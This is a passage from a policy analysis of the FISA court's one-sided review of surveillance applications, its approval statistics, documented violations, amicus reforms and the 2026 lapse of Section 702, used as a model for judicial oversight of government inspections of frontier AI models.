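One-sided hearings are tolerable for ordinary search warrants because the suspect usually finds out about the search. James Carr, who served on the FISA court from 2002 to 2008, explained to the Senate in 2013 how this differs from FISA orders. If prosecutors bring charges after an ordinary search, the defence can challenge the warrant. Even without charges, the suspect can try to recover seized property or sue for damages. An officer who exaggerates in a warrant application therefore runs some risk that a defence lawyer will read it closely.

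The engineer in the example would probably never learn of the surveillance. Most FISA surveillance does not lead to a prosecution, and the government must notify a person only when it uses the evidence against them in a legal proceeding, as the Federal Judicial Center explains. This duty also covers evidence "derived from" the surveillance, but Chin found that the government would not disclose how it interpreted those words. Prosecutors may also be able to rebuild a case from other evidence, and the defendant may then never learn of the surveillance.

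Suppose the engineer does receive notice and asks the trial judge to exclude the evidence. If the Attorney General swears that an open dispute over the application would harm national security, the judge reads the application in private, and the engineer has to challenge the surveillance without seeing it. According to the official text on GovInfo, the judge may show the defence parts of the application only where this is "necessary" to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. If the surveillance was unlawful, the judge must exclude the evidence, as the Supreme Court explained in *FBI v. Fazaga*, reproduced on FindLaw.

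As of 2021, according to Chin, no court had ever forced the government to give a criminal defendant the documents supporting a FISA application. Judge Rovner described the resulting problem in a separate opinion in *United States v. Daoud* (2014). The defendant may know which of the government's claims are wrong but cannot see what it told the FISA court, while the trial judge can see the application but has "only the government's version of the facts". Neither is well placed to discover a false statement, and Rovner found that courts had either overlooked the problem or failed to solve it.

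The first hearing therefore matters far more in the FISA process than in an ordinary warrant case. The one-sided hearing comes from criminal procedure, but the FISA process mostly lacks the later challenge that helps keep the government honest in such hearings.

### What repeated model inspections would look like

A court that oversaw inspections of AI models could also review either individual targets or general rules. If officials suspected a developer of hiding a dangerous ability in one model, they could present their evidence about it, much as the FBI presents its evidence about the engineer. Routine inspections would not fit this pattern, because inspectors would return for each important new model to find out whether it was dangerous and would rarely have probable cause to think so beforehand. For these inspections, officials would more naturally ask a judge to approve standing rules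 on which models they may inspect, how deeply, and what they may copy or keep, which is close to how Section 702 works.

It would prevent the judge from seeing some of the kinds of misuse that the Church Committee documented. A rule that covers every frontier model does not include a reason for inspecting a particular company in a particular month. A judge who approved the rules in January might never learn that officials had sent inspectors in June to a developer whose chief executive had just criticised the President. The judge would also do work that Robertson thought belonged to an agency, such as deciding how much retraining an inspector needs to do and what counts as a trade secret.

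But the practical case for reviewing only rules is much weaker for AI models than for foreign surveillance. A court could not rule separately on hundreds of thousands of targets, but it could manage a few hundred a year. The FISA court received 637 applications for individual surveillance and searches in 2023 and 2024 combined. If ten developers each released a new model every month, a court would have 120 inspections a year to consider. It would have time to ask before each inspection why the government had chosen that model and why it needed that much access.

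## How well has a court that hears only the government worked?

The FISA court has refused very few applications. The yearly figures in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, compiled by the privacy group EPIC, total 36,712 applications for surveillance and searches from 1979 to 2014. The court rejected 12 of them, about one in 3,000, and none before 2003. Critics have long cited such numbers to call the court a rubber stamp. The newest figures look quite different, though much of the difference comes from a change in how officials count.

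### Two counts of the same year

The Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two sets of figures for 2025. By the department's own count, the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court approved all 250 applications for electronic surveillance, eight of them with modifications. The federal courts' administrative office counted 257 proposed applications. Judges granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so they changed or refused 39% of the proposed applications.

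The department counts only signed, final applications. The courts' office also counts drafts that the government dropped after learning the judge would not approve them, and changes that the judge prompted at the draft stage. EPIC's table switches to the courts' figures in 2016, which probably explains most of the jump in recorded rejections from five in 2015 to 34 in 2016 and 71 in 2017.

The table shows the courts' count for the last four years, published by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and, for 2025, by the Department of Justice. The first three rows include some other kinds of requests, such as those for business records. Some rows do not add up exactly because cases carry over from one year to the next.

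| Year | Received | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 358 | 249 | 87 | 16 | 7 |
| 2023 | 363 | 270 | 78 | 13 | 1 |
| 2024 | 352 | 267 | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 (surveillance and searches only) | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

In March 2026 Judge Boasberg, the former presiding judge, rejected the "rubber stamp" label and said that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them, as Swift reported. His figure is close to the one for 2024, when judges modified 21% of the surveillance and search applications. The share rose to 32% in 2025, according to figures the department sent to Congress a month after he spoke.

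Judges may shorten an order, add a reporting duty, redescribe the target or tighten the minimisation rules, and each counts as one modification, whether large or small. If a judge's questions lead the FBI to add facts to a thin application, that does not count. Judge Walton tried a broader measure in 2013. He told senators in a letter, reproduced in Vote Smart's *FISA Court*, that 24.4% of the matters submitted that summer had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The government's statistics for the whole of 2013 showed 34 modifications among 1,588 applications, about 2%. Walton cautioned that deciding what counts as a substantial change can be "a judgment call".

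Courts that review applications very differently can have the same approval rate. In an invented example, two courts each receive 100 drafts, 20 of which are too weak to approve. The judges of the first court read closely and warn the government about all 20. The government fixes 12, drops eight, and files 92 final applications, all of which the court approves. The judges of the second court barely read the drafts, so the government files all 100, and the court approves them all. Both courts have an approval rate of 100%, but the administrative office's method would record eight denials in the first court and none in the second.

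Now suppose that five of the strong-looking drafts in each court leave out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. The judges cannot detect the omissions from the drafts alone, so both courts approve all five, and both sets of statistics count them as granted. A high modification rate does not prove rigour either. The rise in 2025 could have happened because judges became more demanding or because the government's drafts got worse. Somebody has to compare the applications with the FBI's files to find out whether they were true.

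### Seventeen errors

Investigators made that comparison for Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The FBI obtained an order to wiretap him in October 2016 and renewed it three times, so the surveillance lasted about eleven months. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

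The first application treated Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion. It did not mention that another American agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of those contacts. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research the Democrats were paying for. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of the reports. The FBI renewed the order twice more without telling the court about the contradictions. Before the last renewal an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email from the other agency to describe Page as "not a source". Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

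The four judges who approved the applications could not have found the missing facts, which were in files that only the FBI or another agency held. The Woods procedures, the FBI's accuracy check, did little to catch the omissions because they require documents only for the facts an application states. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the orders, but he was not satisfied with the officials' explanations for the errors.

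More than three years passed between the first application and Horowitz's report. The errors came to light largely because Page was at the centre of a national political fight, which gave Horowitz reason to spend some 20 months on the case and interview more than 100 witnesses. A little-known engineer under the same kind of surveillance could not expect such a thorough review.

Within days of the report, Rosemary Collyer, then the court's presiding judge, ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications reliable. The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked sufficient grounds for at least the last two orders. In March 2020 Boasberg, who had succeeded Collyer, barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review over the case from preparing applications for the court.

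The judges had faced something similar before. In September 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications in terrorism cases, and the court barred one FBI agent from appearing before it. The FBI responded in 2001 by adopting the Woods procedures.

After the Page report, Horowitz's office examined 29 other applications, all concerning Americans or permanent residents, from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not produce Woods files for four of them. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in each of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. The Justice Department and the FBI reviewed the same 29 applications and reported about 200 errors to the court, but considered only a handful material. In its final report in September 2021, Horowitz's office counted more than 400 breaches of the Woods procedures in the sample. It also reported that about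 180 files were missing or incomplete among more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

Most of these faults were minor, such as a wrong date or a missing document, and the sample was small and not random. The audits may also have missed the more serious problems, because the auditors checked only whether the FBI's files supported what the applications said. They did not look for facts that the FBI had left out, so nobody knows how common such omissions are. Omissions did the most damage in the Page case.

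An AI developer would be better placed than Page to catch a false claim, because it would immediately recognise a wrong description of its own model if it were allowed to read the application.

### What "relevant" came to mean

A court that hears one side can also get the law wrong for years. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for business records in investigations of terrorism and spying. From 2006 the statute required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. In May 2006 a FISA court judge agreed that the records of nearly every telephone call in the United States met this standard. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since 2001 on the President's authority alone.

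The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because terrorists' calls lay somewhere in the records and analysts could not find them without all the rest. But this reasoning would justify collecting almost anything in bulk, including every bank transfer or hotel booking in the country.

Judges renewed the orders about every 90 days, but until August 2013 none of them wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme. In 2004 a judge had accepted a similar argument about email records, in an opinion that stayed secret. The telephone companies could have objected, but Claire Eagan, the judge who wrote the 2013 opinion, noted that none ever had. Congress renewed Section 215 twice during these years, and many members who voted did not know how the court was interpreting it.

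Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013 by leaking one of the orders. The American Civil Liberties Union could then sue because, as a customer of the company named in the order, it could show that the NSA was collecting its records. A trial judge in New York ruled for the government, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme and called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Congress voted to end bulk collection a few weeks later. By then the court-approved programme had run for nine years, seven of them in secret. An independent federal privacy board had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference in countering a threat to the United States.

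Hearing both sides does not guarantee a different answer, since the New York trial judge heard both and still upheld the programme. But the losing side could appeal, and it won. Nobody with an interest in appealing had taken part in the FISA court's proceedings.

Section 215 lapsed in 2020, leaving a narrower power over business records that may or may not extend to model weights. The government filed only three applications under that power in 2025, according to the Department of Justice.

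A criminal case in New York led to another disagreement with the FISA court, which had for years let the FBI search messages collected under Section 702 for Americans' communications without a warrant. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami in 2011 as he tried to fly to Istanbul. Prosecutors said he was on his way to join a terrorist group in Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty. They did not admit that they had failed to disclose their use of this kind of surveillance until Snowden's leaks forced them to, according to The Intercept (2025). The trial judge let Hasbajrami withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. After an appeals court sent the case back, a new judge ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for its searches, but she also refused to exclude the evidence. Her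 ruling became public in January 2025, more than 13 years after the arrest.

The government may still have other secret interpretations of the law. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a senator on the Intelligence Committee, warned that the public would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, and Snowden's leak two years later supported his warning. In March 2026 Wyden gave a similar warning about "secret law" under Section 702, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026). He said that the secret law directly affected Americans' privacy and that successive administrations had refused to declassify it.

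### Violations the government reported

After the court approves a programme, it learns of violations mostly from the agencies that committed them or from the Justice Department, because the court's rules require the government to report them.

Under the rules of the telephone records programme, analysts could search the records for a number only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the NSA was automatically comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that test. This had gone on since the court first approved the programme, more than two and a half years earlier. Judge Walton wrote that the court's central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the NSA seek the court's approval for each number, except in emergencies. The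 NSA explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The same could easily happen when the government inspects AI models, which are harder to understand than telephone records.

The next problem was the NSA's collection of internet traffic. As of 2011, the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet transactions a year under Section 702, according to Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Some transactions were bundles of messages, such as a view of a whole inbox, and the NSA collected the whole bundle if any message in it was to, from or about a target. In May 2011, nearly three years after Section 702 became law, the government told the court that the NSA had been collecting such bundles all along. Judge John Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year.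 In October he ruled that the NSA's handling of the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misrepresenting a major programme. The NSA had to separate the riskiest material and delete it sooner.

The court's rules now barred analysts from searching the remaining traffic for Americans. In 2016, about five years after that rule took effect, the NSA's inspector general and compliance staff found that analysts were breaking it. The government informed the court in October of that year, days before a ruling on the programme was due. Judge Collyer criticised the NSA's "lack of candor" in not mentioning the internal reviews earlier. She withheld approval until 2017, when the NSA stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one.

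The FBI's searches took longer to bring under control. In 2018 Boasberg rejected the bureau's search rules, partly because the FBI did not keep separate records of its searches for Americans, and the review court upheld him on that point in 2019. The improper searches continued. Justice Department auditors found that FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the bureau made more than 278,000 improper searches in the early 2020s, and the court described the violations as "persistent and widespread". Boasberg and his successors still approved the programme year after year.

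Congress had less success than the court. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading Americans' messages in some ordinary criminal investigations. Goitein testified that the FBI never complied in those six years.

FBI searches for Americans' information have since fallen sharply, from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2021 figure exaggerates the fall, because one investigation of foreign hackers accounted for more than half of the 2021 searches. Still, the later decline is large, and tighter FBI controls and new legal limits probably explain much of it. Goitein acknowledged that the court and the inspector general had found fewer violations, but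 pointed out that the FBI had failed to track searches made with one of its methods. The official totals omit those searches.

### The opinion of March 17, 2026

The court's most recent known dispute with the agencies was also about untracked searches. On March 17, 2026, the court issued an opinion along with its yearly approval of Section 702. The government had not published the opinion as of December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, so the public knows its contents only from press reports.

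These reports concern filters that analysts apply to intercepted messages. For example, an analyst viewing a foreign target's messages can display only those involving a particular American, which gives much the same result as searching for that American by name. According to WIRED's reporting, as summarised in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), the court objected that the filters let analysts do this without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires for a search. The court told the agencies to "re-engineer" the filters, according to government talking points that the New York Times obtained and The American Prospect (2026) quoted. But it approved the surveillance for another year. Without the court's opinion, the public has no official account of who discovered the problem or how long it had lasted.

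Congress received a classified copy in the spring. The chair and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the executive to publish the opinion within 15 days, so that senators could use it in their debate on renewing Section 702. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (Office of Sen. Wyden) reproduces their letter. Wyden's office later said that the executive ignored the request. The law gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to release the opinion, and that deadline passed on September 13 (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then demanded an explanation by November 6. On November 24 EPIC sued for a copy.

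The government is asking Congress to restore Section 702, which lapsed in June, while keeping secret the court's latest findings on how agencies break it. The court depends on the executive here too, since the agencies it criticised help decide how much of the criticism the public may read.

The court habitually finds violations and approves the programme anyway because a judge who refuses outright may shut down surveillance that the government considers vital. Officials say that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. A judge has few ways to test this claim and would bear part of the blame for an attack that followed a refusal. Ordering the agencies to fix the violations is safer for the judge, but the agencies also learn that a violation will seldom end the programme. A court that supervised model inspections would face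 the same pressure if officials said that only their access could prevent a catastrophic cyberattack.

### What the court stopped

The court has also refused requests, some of them important. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI application to use a new surveillance technique, whose details remain classified. The judge found no probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities that the FBI wanted to monitor, according to ODNI (2025). In February 2025 the court turned down a plan to use Section 702 against international drug trafficking. It approved the programme in April, ODNI reported. Goitein objects that the court approved it while acknowledging that it would probably collect more of Americans' communications.

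The violations are partly evidence in the court's favour. The public knows about the NSA's list of telephone numbers and the FBI's searches for campaign donors because officials had to report them to a judge, who wrote about them in opinions that the government eventually released. The telegraph programme that the Church Committee exposed, which no official had to report to any court, ran for 30 years, while most of the later violations lasted two to six years. The court could also impose consequences once it knew of a violation, as it did on the NSA in 2009 and 2011.

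The court was weakest at discovering problems. An inspector general found the errors in the Page applications, a leaker exposed the telephone records programme, and officials inside the executive branch found the NSA's and the FBI's main violations of the court's rules. The judges did best when the problem was visible in the papers before them, as it was in the two refusals of 2025. Even those refusals do not show what a judge can do after hearing only the government, because in the January case the court had appointed an amicus, a security-cleared outsider who advises it. A 2024 law had also made such appointments the normal practice for Section 702 programmes such as the drug plan.

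## What have outside advisers and later reforms changed?

The amicus in the January 2025 case held a position that Congress created in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, after Snowden's leaks. The act gave the FISA court a panel of security-cleared outsiders to consult. Judges could already hear from outsiders but rarely did. At the review court's first hearing, in 2002, the judges accepted two written briefs from outsiders but let only the government speak. John Cline, who co-wrote one of the briefs and later served as an amicus, told Chin that the court had no stamp, so his copy came back with "filed" handwritten on it.

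### Who the advisers are and when they appear

The presiding judges of the FISA court and the review court choose the panel, which must have at least five members. They look for people who know privacy law, intelligence collection or communications technology and can get a security clearance. Members work part-time. The court's roster, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, lists six lawyers and four computer security specialists. One of the lawyers, Marc Zwillinger, represented Yahoo when it fought the government's directives. Another, David Kris, once ran the Justice Department division that prepares FISA applications.

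A judge is expected to appoint an amicus when a case raises a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. In other cases, the judge may decide whether to appoint one. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must name the appointed amici in its yearly report and give the number of cases in which a judge found an appointment inappropriate.

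This test depends on whether the legal question is new, not on whether the facts are doubtful. Chin points out that the Carter Page applications fell into none of the categories in which Congress expected an amicus, since they applied familiar law to a wiretap of one person. An amicus might not have caught the errors anyway. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* explains that amici see the application, the relevant precedents and any other material the court considers relevant to their work. They cannot search the FBI's files, where the missing facts about Page were. They could have asked whether any other agency had dealt with him, but the answer would still have come from the FBI.

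An amicus who loses the argument cannot appeal. Federal courts decide disputes between parties who have something at stake, a requirement called standing, and an amicus is only an adviser. Early drafts of the 2015 act would have let amici appeal, but Congress removed that power because of the standing requirement. The act instead lets a FISA court judge refer a question of law to the review court after ruling on it, so the judge who rejected an amicus's argument decides whether a higher court will hear it.

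### Losing in 2015 and winning in 2018

Amici have argued twice about the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702, with different results. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, argued that the FBI should not be free to search the messages for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan approved the FBI's rules but ordered the government to tell the court whenever such a search led agents to read an American's messages.

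In the 2018 case in which Judge Boasberg rejected the FBI's rules, the amici argued that the FBI had to record which of its searches concerned Americans. They also proposed that agents write down their reasons before reading the results. The review court agreed with Boasberg about the missing records, and the FBI then accepted both requirements. The amici had a stronger argument than Jeffress because the FBI was breaking an explicit rule. Congress had passed a law that January requiring a record of every search term used for an American. Jeffress had asked the judge to find a limit that the statute did not spell out. Even so, the FBI's improper searches continued for years after the ruling.

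A judge can also use an amicus to check the government's promises. After the Page report, Judge Collyer asked Kris to assess the FBI's plan for making its applications accurate. Kris found the plan insufficient, and Boasberg adopted some of the changes he suggested. President Trump attacked the appointment because Kris had publicly defended the surveillance of Page.

For the fullest study of the panel, Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. Chin concluded that the amici did little to slow intelligence collection and had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties. The evidence is incomplete because amici are not allowed to discuss their classified cases and the published opinions may not be typical. But the conclusion would change only if the amici had won many victories that remain secret, and the government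 has little reason to hide rulings that make the court look independent.

### Plans for a stronger opponent

Chin would replace the occasional adviser with a permanent special advocate's office at the court, responsible for opposing the government. Congress considered such an office before the 2015 act and chose the panel instead. Chin's version adds a duty to audit applications after the court has approved them, which is the part of the plan most relevant to the Page case. An advocate who saw only the judge's papers would miss the same omissions, but one who could compare a sample of applications with the FBI's files might find them. The FBI would also know that someone outside the executive branch might check its applications.

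*Procedural Protections in a Secret Court*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, suggests a smaller change. Amici could flag a ruling for the review court, which would then decide whether to take the case. The article argues that this avoids the standing problem because no amicus would formally appeal. If amici could get a judge's rulings reversed, however, that judge would have a reason not to appoint them, so the article recommends that another FISA court judge decide on the appointment. It also argues that amici would be unlikely to flag too many cases, because they appear repeatedly before the same fourteen judges and would lose credibility.

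The plan is more open to legal challenge than the article suggests. The article compares the new power to the Federal Trade Commission's power to review its own judges' decisions without an appeal. But the commission is an agency, and a court that reopened a case the only party had won might face the same constitutional objection that stopped Congress from letting amici appeal. Flagging also helps only in cases that have an amicus, so it would not have helped Page.

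The Senate tried to close that gap in 2020. It voted 77 to 19 to adopt an amendment from Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that would have extended the use of amici to sensitive cases, such as those involving political campaigns, religious groups or the press. The amendment would also have required the government to disclose evidence that favoured the target. The amended bill never became law.

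Opponents of a permanent advocate worry about delay, secrecy and candour. Chin found that amici did not seriously slow collection, but this only partly answers the worry about delay, because amici have mostly worked on large legal questions, for which the court had weeks, and not on urgent wiretaps. The workload would still be manageable. The government filed only about five final applications a week for individual surveillance and searches in 2025, and it need not wait for the court in an emergency. The court has shared classified papers with outsiders for more than ten years, so the secrecy objection is now about letting more people see more of them.

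John Bates, who had presided over the FISA court, argued in a letter to Congress that an opponent in court would interfere with the government's "heightened duty of candor". Lawyers who appear without an opponent must volunteer the weaknesses in their own case, and Bates feared that they would volunteer less if an opponent could use those weaknesses against them. Congress relied partly on this letter when it rejected the special advocate. Yet Bates himself had complained in 2011 that the government had repeatedly misrepresented major programmes. An opponent would probably not have discovered those misrepresentations either, since the facts were inside the NSA, but the duty of candour was not working well enough to justify excluding opponents to protect it.

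A developer contesting an inspection would avoid several of these problems. It would have standing because the government would be demanding its property, and it could choose its own lawyers and appeal. The FISA court's four technical amici all come from computer security, so even they might need help with a dispute about how a language model works.

### What the public gets to read

Amici argue in secret, so lawyers outside the court can find a flaw in a ruling only if the government publishes it. The 2015 act, as published on GovInfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish it "to the greatest extent practicable". Under this rule, the public has learned about rulings that would previously have stayed secret permanently.

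The duty has wide exceptions. The director can publish an opinion with passages blacked out, often the ones that explain what the government was doing. The public knows, for example, why a judge refused the FBI's new surveillance technique in January 2025, but not what the technique was. A reader can follow the law in such an opinion without being able to tell whether the judge understood the facts. The director may also withhold an opinion altogether to protect national security, but must then publish a summary of the legal interpretation. The Attorney General, who represents one side in the case, prepares this summary, which must state that it is not part of the court's opinion.

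Until 2024 the review had no deadline. Congress then gave the director 180 days, counted from the start of the review rather than from the day the judge signs the opinion. Baratta put the deadline for the opinion of March 17, 2026 at September 13, which assumes that the review began on the day of the ruling. The government could argue for a later date, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders wrote on May 1 that the review was already under way, according to the Office of Sen. Wyden, so the 180 days ended by October 28 at the latest.

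Congress attached no penalty to the deadline. EPIC brought its November lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records, after ODNI failed to respond to EPIC's October request. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in a separate case that the Constitution gives the public a right to see the court's major opinions. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2021, with two justices dissenting.

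### Fifty-six reforms

Congress's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) renewed Section 702 for two years and made many other changes to FISA. Supporters counted 56 reforms, but the Brennan Center's *RISAA* responded that all 56 preserved the status quo.

The act made appointing amici the normal practice in the yearly review of Section 702, where the government's requests affect the most people, but it also confined them to the issues that the court identifies. Restore the Fourth (2026), a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, lists this limit as a weakening of oversight. The limit saves time, but it keeps amici from raising issues the court has overlooked, which is when they are most needed. For example, the judge who accepted the government's reading of "relevant" in 2006 might not have thought to ask an amicus about it.

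The act requires the court to have an attorney review applications to wiretap or search Americans, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. The attorney writes an analysis of the evidence and any weaknesses. The court's legal advisors were already doing much the same, so the rule mainly ensures that the review happens. Renewals must also now go back to the judge who approved the first order, unless that judge has left the court. A returning judge can notice when the promised evidence fails to appear or the FBI's story changes. No judge had that chance in the Page case, because each application went to a different one. The drawback is that no new judge examines the case, and the returning judge may be reluctant to admit that the first approval was a mistake.

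Other provisions respond to the Page report. Applicants must certify that they have told the Justice Department's lawyers about any information that might reasonably call the application into question. The act also restricts the use of press reports and of research paid for by political campaigns. Certification could expose a dishonest official to punishment, but it does not reveal to the judge facts that the official has overlooked or thinks unimportant.

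The act's longest provisions deal with the FBI's searches for Americans. Staff need approval from a supervisor or an attorney before each search, unless they reasonably believe it could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. They must also complete training every year and record the facts that justify each search. A search for a politician, a candidate or a journalist needs approval from the FBI's deputy director, a post that Dan Bongino, a political commentator, took in 2025. The FISA court may waive several of these requirements if it finds that other measures would work about as well. The Justice Department had to audit every search for an American within 180 days, but that duty was due to expire within two years.

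The act also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Restore the Fourth, citing the Brennan Center's count, says the ban would have kept the FBI from accessing Americans' messages in just two instances in 2022. An amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie, according to Legilist's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

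One part of the act undid a victory over the government. The unnamed company had successfully challenged a Section 702 directive by arguing that it was not the kind of communications provider the statute covered. Congress responded by widening the definition. Critics thought the new wording was far too broad, but at least Congress made the change in public, after a court had heard both sides and ruled that the government lacked the power it wanted.

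### Members of Congress in the courtroom

The House voted 269 to 153 for an amendment by Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, to let congressional leaders attend the FISA court's proceedings. The amendment became part of the 2024 act. Before then, the court's hearings had been closed to legislators for nearly half a century.

A member who attends can see how the court applies those rules and propose a change, but cannot question the witness, argue against the application or publicly describe a classified hearing. Wyden has had access to secret interpretations of surveillance law for years as a member of the Intelligence Committee, but has mostly had to warn about them in general terms. Attendance is also riskier in individual cases than in programme reviews, because a politician might learn that the FBI is investigating a rival or an ally. A draft bill to renew Section 702 in 2026 included a section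 on attendance procedures, which suggests the 2024 rule had not settled how the visits should work.

### The fight of 2026

Two new amici, Jennifer Daskal and Stuart Nash, joined the court's panel on February 1, 2026. Daskal's appointment caused a political dispute. She had worked for Human Rights Watch and in the Obama and Biden administrations. That background suits a role arguing for civil liberties but also invites charges of partisanship. In April, Roy's *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026) proposed that Congress nominate candidates for the panel and that the presiding judges make the appointments. The draft renewal bill with the section on attendance would also change how the court designates amici.

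The complaint behind these proposals is reasonable, since judges now choose the people who will criticise the government's case before them. Letting party leaders propose the names could make the panel more varied, or it could fill the panel with people chosen mainly for their loyalty. Changing how amici are selected would not by itself let them see more documents or take a case to the review court.

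Congress spent much more of the spring debating whether to renew Section 702 at all. The law was due to expire on April 20. Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement helped defeat a five-year and an 18-month extension in the House. On April 29 the House passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, as Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported. The Senate did not take it up. Congress had already extended the law by ten days, and on April 30 it added 45 more, according to The Washington Times (2026). Wyden's condition was that the government declassify the March opinion, but it did not.

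President Trump then made Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal ally, acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on June 5. Six days later, 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats in the House voted against another short extension, and Section 702 expired on June 12. The rest of Title VII of FISA expired with it, as the Congressional Research Service explains. That title also contained protections, including a requirement that the government get a court order to target Americans abroad. The amicus panel survived because its rules are in another part of FISA.

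A transition clause in the 2008 law kept the court's March approval in force, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still obey the government's directives until then, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Some members of Congress feared that companies would go to court and stop supplying messages while they waited for a ruling, though people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that no court had tested the theory as of July.

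The continued collection removed much of the pressure for a deal. Roll Call reported that members who had warned of disaster in June had moved on to other business in July. Trump also made a deal harder by saying he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated voter identification bill. Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, has since replaced Pulte, but Congress had not renewed the law by late November.

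Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November elections. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want a renewal before the new members arrive. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which would make it hard to vote against. Wyden opposes renewal without major reform and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving that reform.

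In the meantime, the surveillance relies on a ruling that the public cannot read. A legislature that wanted a court to approve yearly rules for inspecting AI models could prevent this by making every approval expire with the law that authorizes it.

### Opposition and paperwork

The amicus panel did the most to bring disagreement into the courtroom. Its members could tell judges when they thought the government was wrong about the law, which helped produce a ruling against the FBI in 2018. The 2024 presumption in favour of amici in Section 702 reviews extended the practice, although the limit on their arguments reduced the benefit. The attorney who reviews applications about Americans may point out weaknesses but works for the judge and has no duty to oppose the government, and members of Congress may only observe.

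Most of the other reforms added certificates, approvals, training or reports. Having to ask a supervisor and write down a reason probably deterred many careless searches for Americans, and helps explain why the FBI now records far fewer of them. The decline began before the 2024 act, when the FBI adopted similar rules itself, so the act explains only part of it. These requirements also affect only the actions they cover, and the filters in the March 2026 dispute let analysts avoid them.

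The same gap could exist in model inspections. A developer's lawyers can oppose an inspection before it starts, but they will not be present if officials later run a copied model for a new purpose. Officials would have to log each use of the copy, and someone outside their agency would have to check the computers for unlogged uses.

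## How does the United States government get access to frontier models now?

The American government gets access to frontier models mainly because developers agree to provide it, and no judge has to approve that access. The oldest arrangements are testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. A June 2026 executive order added a larger programme in which the NSA has a central role. Developers can decline, but the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI that month made declining look risky.

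### Testing by agreement

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, and on May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

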